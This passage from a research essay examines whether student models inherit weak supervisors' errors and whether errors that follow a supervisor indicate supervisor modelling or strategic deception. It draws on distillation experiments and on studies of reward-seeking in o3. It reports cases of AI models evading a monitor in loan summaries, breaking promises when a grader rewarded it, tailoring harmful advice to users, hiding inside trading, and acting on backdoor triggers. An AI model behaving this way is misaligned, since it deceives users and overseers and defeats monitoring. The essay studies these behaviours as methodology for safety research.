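The paper's two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. The student can represent one direction but not the other, and A is 2. Two supervisors, with squared errors of 8 and 2, each train a separate student. The example varies only which supervisor's error lies in the direction the student can represent.

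| | Supervisor's squared error | Part the student inherits | Student's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger error outside S | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Larger error inside S | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both cases, but the students' average risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. If the larger error lies outside S, the less accurate supervisor produces the better student.

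In this theory, replacing supervisor J with supervisor K changes the student's answers by exactly P(e_K − e_J). A swap therefore detects a difference between two supervisors only if the student can represent it. In another of the paper's examples, the two supervisors have errors u + v and u − v, where u lies inside S, v lies outside it, and both have size 1. Both students inherit u, so swapping the supervisors would not change the student's answers, even though each student has inherited half of its supervisor's squared error. Comparison with a student trained on the truth would reveal the inherited error, because that student's risk would be lower by 1.

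A larger student isn't necessarily safer. If the student in the table could represent both directions, A would fall to 0, but it would inherit its supervisor's entire error. Its average risk would be 5 with either supervisor, compared with the smaller student's 3 with one and 6 with the other. Projecting an error onto a larger space that contains the old one never reduces the part the student inherits.

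But the larger student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, so the theory leaves out something important about real models. It doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole neural network or adjusting the training settings separately for each set of labels.

### Errors that are costly to copy

A student may also drop an error because fitting it would force other mistakes. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a few examples that closely resemble many correctly labelled ones. A student that treats similar examples alike can't copy those errors without also getting many of the correctly labelled examples wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this idea to derive a limit on the student's error rate.

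Their supervisor is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word. Lang and colleagues instead used a student built on SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. This student could not fit the rule's labels exactly. The table gives the worst of five training runs, for reviews that the rule labelled:

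| True label | Rule's error rate | Student's disagreement with the rule | Expansion | Student's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.848 | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.497 | 35% |

Expansion, written c, measures how closely the correctly labelled reviews are connected to the mislabelled ones through paraphrases. If a large enough set of reviews makes up a share x of the correctly labelled ones, its paraphrases must include more than a share cx of the mislabelled ones. The limit is:

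student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + r

Here, d is the student's disagreement with the rule, α is the rule's error rate, and r allows for reviews on which the student's verdict changes when someone rewords them. Without r, the limit for negative reviews is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272) = 0.09. This is below the rule's error rate of 0.11, so the student should correct some of the rule's errors. A tighter version gives 0.05. For positive reviews, the limit is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.746) = 0.37, which is above the rule's error rate of 0.33 and so does not guarantee any improvement.

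The student misclassified 35% of positive reviews and disagreed with the rule on 29% of these reviews, so it did not just copy the rule. If both figures come from the same run, the student corrected about 13.5 percentage points of the rule's errors and added about 15.5 points of its own. It therefore dropped roughly two-fifths of the rule's errors without becoming more accurate. It may have learned the errors it kept from the rule, or those reviews may be hard to classify. Training the same student on a rule with two different words would help separate these explanations.

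The experiment covers only one rule and one kind of text. Lang and colleagues also had to approximate c, which is a minimum over many sets of reviews. Their search may have missed the worst set, in which case the true value is lower and the limit is weaker.

### Errors the student hardly ever makes

A student may not pick up a supervisor's error, even one it can easily represent, if training depends on the student's own answers. *ErrOPD* tested this with on-policy distillation, where a student writes answers and a teacher model assesses each token. The teachers were larger than the students, so this isn't weak supervision, but the researchers knew which error they had planted.

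They compared two training objectives based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At each point in the student's answer, forward KL trains the student towards the token the teacher would generate. Reverse KL makes the token the student generated more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

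The task was to score eight items and return them as a list. The researchers fine-tuned some teachers to stop after the seventh item and others to repeat an earlier item's ID, each in about a fifth of their answers. The students almost never made either error at the start. Training lasted 42 steps with 128 answers each. The last two columns show how much the student's error rate rose, in percentage points:

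| Student | Planted error | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Stops early | 19.4% | 13.4 | Under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Stops early | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Repeats an ID | 20.1% | 19.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Repeats an ID | 18.8% | 14.3 | 0 |

Each student had two teachers with similar error rates but different errors, which is close to a supervisor swap. If neither teacher's student picked up the other teacher's error, the swap contrast would be about 33 points for Qwen3 and 34 for Llama under forward KL, but about zero under reverse KL. The training objective alone would then determine whether the students' errors appeared to follow their teachers.

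The likely reason is that reverse KL gives a small push to anything the student rarely does. Let p be the student's probability of making the error at a given point and q the teacher's. In a simplified model, each visit to that point changes the student's log odds of making the error in proportion to:

- forward KL: 2(q − p)
- reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × (log odds of q − log odds of p)

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the values are about 0.4 and 0.008, so forward KL pushes nearly 50 times as hard. The model correctly predicts which objective passes on the error, but not how fast.

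Reverse KL passed on almost nothing in 42 steps even when it considered every possible next token, so the student's failure to sample the error doesn't fully explain why so little transferred. When the researchers scaled up this version's update to match the size of forward KL's at the point where the list could end, without changing its direction, Qwen3 stopped early in 20% of answers and Llama in 24%.

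To find out how often a student must already make the error, they prepared students with different starting rates and trained them with reverse KL:

| Student | Stops early before training | Rise after 42 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.11% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.09% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33% | 14.7 points |

The threshold was therefore around 0.1% for Qwen3 and between 0.09% and 0.33% for Qwen3.5. Errors this rare are easy to miss. If a student makes an error in 0.11% of its answers, a sample of 800 answers has about a 41% chance of containing no example of it. Researchers would need about 3,000 answers without the error to be reasonably confident that its rate is below 0.1%.

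*ErrOPD* also found exceptions to this threshold:

- With five times as many training steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 runs learned to stop early. On the same task, so did 2 of 8 runs with an Olmo 3 student and 1 of 24 with Llama. Reverse KL can therefore delay an error without preventing it.
- A common habit can carry a rare error with it. One student often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. As training corrected the overruns, early stopping rose by 9 points. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overruns equally well and passed on no early stopping.
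- On maths problems, a student adopted phrases typical of its teacher whether or not it had used them before. This training lasted only 30 steps, but its learning rate was ten times as high and each step used eight times as many answers. Multiplying learning rate, answers per step and steps gives about 57 times the training of the main runs. For phrases missing from 1,024 of its starting answers, it typically closed 97% of the gap to the teacher's rate of use.

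The threshold thus applies to planted errors at a single point and to small amounts of training. The outcome of reinforcement learning from a judge similarly depends on the student's habits, which is why Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure includes how often the student already uses an exploit.

Scoring can also hide an inherited error. Researchers often test a model by always taking its most likely next token. On this test, the Qwen3 students' lists were almost all valid, even when the students stopped early about as often as their teacher in randomly sampled answers. If the correct continuation has an 80% chance and the error has a 20% chance, the test never shows the error. A swap scored only this way could give a contrast of zero even if the students had fully learned their teachers' errors.

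### Testing whether the student could have learned the errors

Errors that are easy to learn, such as those made by a simple rule, can serve as a positive control, a condition where the effect should appear if the experiment can detect it. *ErrOPD* used forward KL this way. It also fine-tuned a student directly on the teacher's answers, using the same prompts, batch size, learning rate and number of steps as for reverse KL. Early stopping rose by 10 points, so the student could learn the error within 42 steps.

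Another *ErrOPD* experiment shows why such a test needs a control. The task was to list the names in a text, and the teacher made a planted error in 14.5% of its answers. Students trained with reverse KL never made that error in 18,600 answers, but students trained with forward KL made it in only 0.6% of answers after 42 steps, because they rarely reached the point where it could occur. *ErrOPD* therefore treats the test as uninformative about whether reverse KL keeps rare errors out.

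Burns and colleagues made copying as easy as possible by stating the weak supervisor's answer in a sentence added to each prompt. Students then recovered 0.002 of the performance gap on average, compared with about 0.2 without the sentence. Adding the term that rewards confident predictions raised this to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 with the same term on the original tasks, though results varied between tasks.

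Researchers could use the same method in a swap by showing each student its own supervisor's verdict during training and testing. A student that always copied the verdict would get everything in its own supervisor's private blind spot wrong and everything in the other's right. The contrast would be (100 − 0) − (0 − 100) = 200 points, the highest possible value. A much lower result would point to a problem with the training or scoring. A high result would show only that the student can repeat a verdict it has just read, not that it can learn which questions supervisor C gets wrong.

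A null result therefore needs several controls, from easy to demanding:

| Control | What success shows | What failure would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt | Training can produce copying, and the scoring detects it | The training or scoring doesn't work |
| Mislabel the longest questions for one student and the shortest for the other | The student can carry a simple error pattern to new questions | Training may be too short or too weak |
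| Train a separate copy of the student to predict the real supervisors' verdicts | The student can represent these supervisors' errors | The errors may be beyond this student |
| Before training on the student's own answers, count how often it makes each error | Training has something to reinforce | The student may have had too little chance to pick up the errors |

The most informative control for supervised training tests whether the student can learn to predict the real supervisors' verdicts. Researchers give a separate copy of the student many extra examples from C's and L's private blind spots, then test whether it can predict which new questions each supervisor gets wrong. If it can't, a contrast of zero in the main swap is little evidence that the student prefers the truth. If it can, a contrast of zero means the student in the main swap dropped errors that it was able to learn. Burns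 and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the better imitator will learn more of the supervisor's errors under ordinary fine-tuning.

When training uses the student's own answers, researchers can plant both supervisors' errors in the student at the same low rate, such as 0.5%. If they plant only one supervisor's errors, only the student trained by that supervisor may change, which would halve the contrast. With planted errors, though, the swap tests whether a supervisor strengthens an error the student already makes, not whether the student would have started making it unaided.

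The controls also help researchers judge how small a null result is. Suppose the contrast is 40 points for the control with long and short questions and 2 points, with a standard error of 7, for the real supervisors. Leaving aside variation between training runs, the 95% interval for the real supervisors runs from −12 to 16 points. Their errors could still have had up to about 40% of the effect of the control's easy errors, so researchers could not conclude that the student had ignored them.

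## Do errors that follow the supervisor show strategy?

A clearly positive swap contrast means that a student's errors depend on which supervisor trained it. This is poor evidence of either supervisor modelling or strategic deception, because errors can change with the supervisor without any strategy, and a strategic student can make the same errors under every supervisor. Supervisor modelling means that the student gives wrong answers because it expects its supervisor to accept them, and it is the least we should require before calling a student strategic. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) require more in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

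### Errors that move without strategy

Yue and Vance made Llama refuse to name the capitals of most states that no longer exist by changing a grader's verdicts on just twelve answers. A simple rule accounts for this: say "I don't know" when asked for the capital of such a state. The student can learn that rule from its rewards without representing who gives them or why.

Under the strict judges, Llama also refused most of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, which is evidence against Llama having a detailed model of its judge. An accepted answer earned more than a refusal, so a student that could predict its judge's verdicts would have answered those questions. A student with only a rough idea of its judge might still have refused, so the result is compatible with supervisor modelling but doesn't require it.

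Smith and colleagues describe such cases with a scale from animal research. A stick insect deceives predators passively, through the shape of its body. Conditioned deception is learned, as when a dog whines at the door when it only wants to play, perhaps because it has learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff is tactical deception, because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

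Two identical students can learn different errors if their supervisors reward different ones. The errors then follow the supervisors, but that doesn't show that either student reasons about what its supervisor believes. Smith and colleagues suggest observing what a student does when its supervisor is clearly sceptical. If it keeps making the same error, it is probably acting from habit.

Even an error that fits one particular monitor can be a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or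 it may only have acquired a tendency to write harsher summaries of some people. Smith and colleagues would expect the acquired tendency in such a narrow task. Swapping the monitor for one that penalized harsh wording wouldn't settle the matter, because training might then have led to a different way around the monitor whether or not the model had a plan.

### Strategy that leaves the errors in place

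Suppose a student can roughly predict what weak supervisors miss, and deliberately errs only on questions it predicts any of them would misjudge. This strategy doesn't depend on whether supervisor C or supervisor L is in charge. In the invented case, C and L both misjudge the same 30 questions. If the student gets 60% of those wrong and 10% of the questions in each private blind spot, regardless of which supervisor trained it, the swap contrast is (10 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 0.

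Comparing this student with a truth-trained one would reveal its extra errors on the 30 shared questions, but it wouldn't show strategy. Both supervisors mislabelled those questions, so students that merely imitate would make extra errors there too. Rescoring the answers with a new judge wouldn't distinguish strategy from imitation either. Zhou's student, trained under one judge, made errors that judges from other developers also accepted more often, and a weakness the judges share can explain that without any strategy.

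The student might also give no sign of its strategy during the test. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that gave harmful advice mainly to users whose profiles suggested that they would reward it, and the chatbot passed standard tests that lacked such profiles. That chatbot may or may not have been strategic, but a student that acts on its strategy only when it sees a cue will show no contrast on questions that lack the cue.

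### A Bayesian example

Suppose that before a swap, a researcher gives item difficulty a probability of 50%, imitation 40% and supervisor modelling 10%. The researcher then estimates how likely a clearly positive contrast would be under each explanation. These numbers are invented:

- **Item difficulty, 5%.** Chance or a poorly matched comparison could still produce a contrast.
- **Imitation, 80%.** The student may fail to learn its supervisor's errors.
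- **Supervisor modelling, 70%.** The student may model weak supervisors in general instead of its own.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching estimate, then divides each product by the sum of the products. For a positive contrast, that sum is 0.025 + 0.32 + 0.07 = 0.415.

| | Before the swap | After a clear contrast | After no clear contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item difficulty | 50% | 6% | 81% |
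| Imitation | 40% | 77% | 14% |
| Supervisor modelling | 10% | 17% | 5% |

A contrast is 16 times as likely under imitation as under item difficulty, so observing one nearly rules out item difficulty. The probability of supervisor modelling rises from 10% to 17%, but only because item difficulty has become much less likely. A developer could mistake this rise for evidence of strategy. Supervisor modelling has become slightly less likely relative to imitation, with the odds in favour of imitation rising from 4:1 to about 4.6:1. A researcher who had already ruled out item difficulty would lower the probability of supervisor modelling from 20% to 18%.

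Different estimates would give different results. But a contrast is strong evidence for supervisor modelling only if imitation rarely produces one, and simple learned rules seem able to produce large contrasts. The explanations can also all be true of the same student on different questions. The probabilities then apply to a given group of errors.

### The supervisor's own mistake, or any mistake it would miss

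To separate imitation from supervisor modelling, researchers need tests where the two would produce different results. Suppose the correct answer to a chemistry question is 41. Supervisor C would answer 31 but would also accept 38.274 because it looks precise. A student that has copied C's answers should tend to say 31. A student that estimates what C will accept could give any answer C would pass, including ones C would never produce. Researchers could start by having C answer the test questions, then counting how many of the student's errors match C's and how many differ but still win C's approval.

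Both results have a simple alternative explanation. C will probably accept its own answer, 31, so a student that models C has good reason to give it. A student may answer 38.274 because it has learned from C's verdicts that precise-looking numbers are right, which is still imitation. If C only scores answers and never supplies labels, the student may not have seen C's answers, and matching errors could come from similar pretraining.

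The comparison is more useful on a new kind of problem, where the student would have to work out from C's abilities what C would miss. Suppose C can't reliably multiply large numbers, and the training questions never required it. If C's student started making errors in large products but not small ones, and L's student didn't show this pattern, it would be harder to attribute the errors to a pattern in C's verdicts. Researchers would still have to check that C's student hadn't become worse at multiplication.

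### When the student can't decline

When a student declines a question, blocking "I don't know" can show whether it can still answer correctly, as it usually could in Yue and Vance's experiments. But in the four answer-key runs where the Qwen student came to decline every question, its forced answers were right only 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained student. In those runs, the student had also lost some of its ability to answer correctly.

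If a student refuses a question and later gives the right answer, ignorance is a poor explanation for the refusal. But the later answer doesn't show that the refusal was strategic, because a student with a learned habit of declining would also still know the answer.

Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model, it was very difficult to make it drop that identity, and they think the prompt really had changed its belief about what it was. A student that answers the same question differently in two prompts may likewise believe different things in each, without hiding anything. So if a task has no option to decline and researchers ask the question again in a different prompt, a right answer there doesn't prove that the student knew it all along.

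A model can also knowingly give a wrong answer without hiding that it did so. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A program that checked only the letter would miss this explanation and record the answer as deception.

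### A blind spot known only from a description

Copying is a much less likely explanation if a student's errors move into a blind spot that it has only read about. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a related experiment with graders, the automatic processes that score a model's output in training. They wanted to know whether a model does what it believes the grader rewards when users or developers want something else, which they call reward-seeking. The method has four steps:

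1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world where the grader and another authority want opposite things. In one version, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Both copies perform the same tasks, and the prompts don't state either preference.
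4. The researchers compare how often each copy behaves in a given way.

For a behaviour such as breaking a promise to finish a task, the result is:

gap = rate when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents describe what each authority rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't just copy the behaviour. Both copies get about the same number of documents for each authority, so mere exposure to an idea should affect them alike.

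The second authority guards against a problem that Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. In early experiments, they described only one authority's preference at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law favoured a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that reads only about a grader's preference could also infer that users want the same thing, and follow the preference to help them. Telling the model that users and the grader want different things rules this out.

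The main subjects were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
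| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew on a task where the model could falsify a report, and on average over 14 coding tests that measured only harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during training, so the later model had not simply become more suggestible.

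The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, whereas the belief that the grader rewards honesty cut promise-breaking to 9%. This resembles the test with the sceptical owner. The model stopped a behaviour when it came to believe that the behaviour was no longer rewarded, which a fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't explain.

Someone who favours imitation could reply that reinforcement learning may have taught the model a more general habit of doing whatever it associates with the word "grader". The model would then use its beliefs about the grader, but without any further aim. Højmark and colleagues count such a model as reward-seeking, and they don't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification.

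Their evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run. A null result would be hard to interpret because models often failed to use the implanted beliefs in complex tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Differences between the documents could favour one authority, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew, since the early and late versions of the model were trained on the same documents.

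For a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers could adapt the method by describing errors that a supervisor misses. One copy of the student would read that a new supervisor checks signs but not units, and the other would read that the supervisor checks units but not signs. Both copies would read about each kind of error equally often, so general carelessness about units couldn't produce a difference between them. Stating the weakness in the prompt would be simpler, but Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognized such a statement as a test. Because it recognized the test, GPT-5.5 chose the style that users preferred. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

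In the Bayesian example, suppose that errors move into a described blind spot with a probability of 60% under supervisor modelling, 10% under imitation and 5% under item difficulty. If a positive contrast had already put supervisor modelling at 17%, seeing the errors move would raise it to 56%. But if a general habit of pleasing graders made this result 30% likely under imitation instead of 10%, supervisor modelling would reach only 30%. The test's value therefore depends mostly on how well the researchers can rule out that habit.

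Capable agents may also seek out such information themselves. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the most common reason OpenAI's agents gave for joining an attack on the company Hugging Face was to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Errors that serve a second goal

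A student can predict what its supervisor will miss without having an objective that the supervisor's mistakes would advance. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls deception strategic only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects the misleading output for that reason. Describing a blind spot mainly tests whether the student represents what the supervisor would accept. To test for an objective, researchers can check whether the errors are useful to the student.

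Suppose a student answers questions about household products, and its developer also rewards it for sales of one brand. Half of the possible errors in each supervisor's private blind spot would help that brand. A strategic student should err mainly in the helpful half of its own supervisor's private blind spot, whether that supervisor is C or L. A student that only imitates its supervisor should err in both halves.

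Ordinary training could produce the same pattern, though. The reward for sales would encourage answers that favour the brand everywhere, and C's rejections would train out the wrong ones wherever C judges well. The remaining errors would help the brand and C would miss them, even though the student had never looked for errors that did both. The same difficulty applies to the students that Yang and colleagues trained with a conflicting goal, because the goal was part of their training.

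Researchers could avoid this by introducing the second goal only after training, in the instructions for new questions. They would give some copies of the student a reason to mislead, give others none, and compare the two groups. Shi and colleagues call this incentive-sensitive evaluation. But a student given such instructions may be playing a part. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt that cast it as a Secret Service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. It answered with a scene from a story, including a description of the agent's posture. The benchmark that the prompt came from would score that reply as dishonest, although Gemini may not have been trying to make any real person believe it.

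### What each result would support

None of these results is certain under any explanation, so the table gives only what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| Result | Item difficulty | Imitation | Supervisor modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive swap contrast | Unlikely | Expected if the student can learn the errors | Expected if the student tells its supervisors apart |
| No contrast, but more errors than a truth-trained student in the shared blind spot | Unlikely | Expected | Expected if the student models weak supervisors in general |
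| Student repeats its supervisor's own wrong answers more than a student of the other supervisor does | Unlikely | Expected if it trained on those answers | Possible |
| Student makes new kinds of error that only its own supervisor would miss | Unlikely | Possible if they share a visible feature with old ones | Expected |
| Right answer returns when the student can't decline | Unlikely | Expected if it learned only when to decline | Expected |
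| Errors move into a blind spot that the student has only read about | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless it has a general habit of following graders | Expected |
| Errors fall mainly where they serve a goal introduced after training | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless it is following instructions or playing a part | Expected only if it pursues that goal |

### No agreed cases of strategy

Researchers could judge these tests better if they tried them on students already known to be strategic. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently call strategic. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In conversation, we also can't easily catch the model acting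 against its stated beliefs, because its words are its only actions.

Some models write out a plan to deceive before they answer, and Smith and colleagues accept that such cases are usually clear. But researchers who relied on written reasoning would count a model as honest whenever it didn't write its plan down. This is a concern because Højmark and colleagues found that, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

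Training a model to have a known goal is another way to get labelled cases. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, their method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They acknowledge that this brief training probably instilled surface patterns instead of deep preferences. A model with only a habit of pleasing graders can therefore show a large gap under this method, so a large gap in another model isn't by itself evidence of strategy.

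Shi and colleagues accept that the same output can fit either behavioural deception (misleading output that arises as a side effect of training) or strategic deception. For example, a model might wrongly tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have learned to agree with users because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. Shi and colleagues treat the two kinds of deception as ends of a scale and place each case according to the best-supported explanation of the output, which may be a mixture.

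The two papers still disagree about some of the best-known cases. Shi and colleagues' documented examples of strategic deception include a simulated trading agent that hid its use of inside information, and models that kept misbehaving in response to a trigger after safety training. Smith and colleagues doubt both, since the trading agent may have been playing a character and the triggered behaviour may be a conditioned reflex. Without agreed cases, researchers can't measure how often a strategic student would pass any of these tests, so estimates like the 60% in the Bayesian example have to rest on argument.
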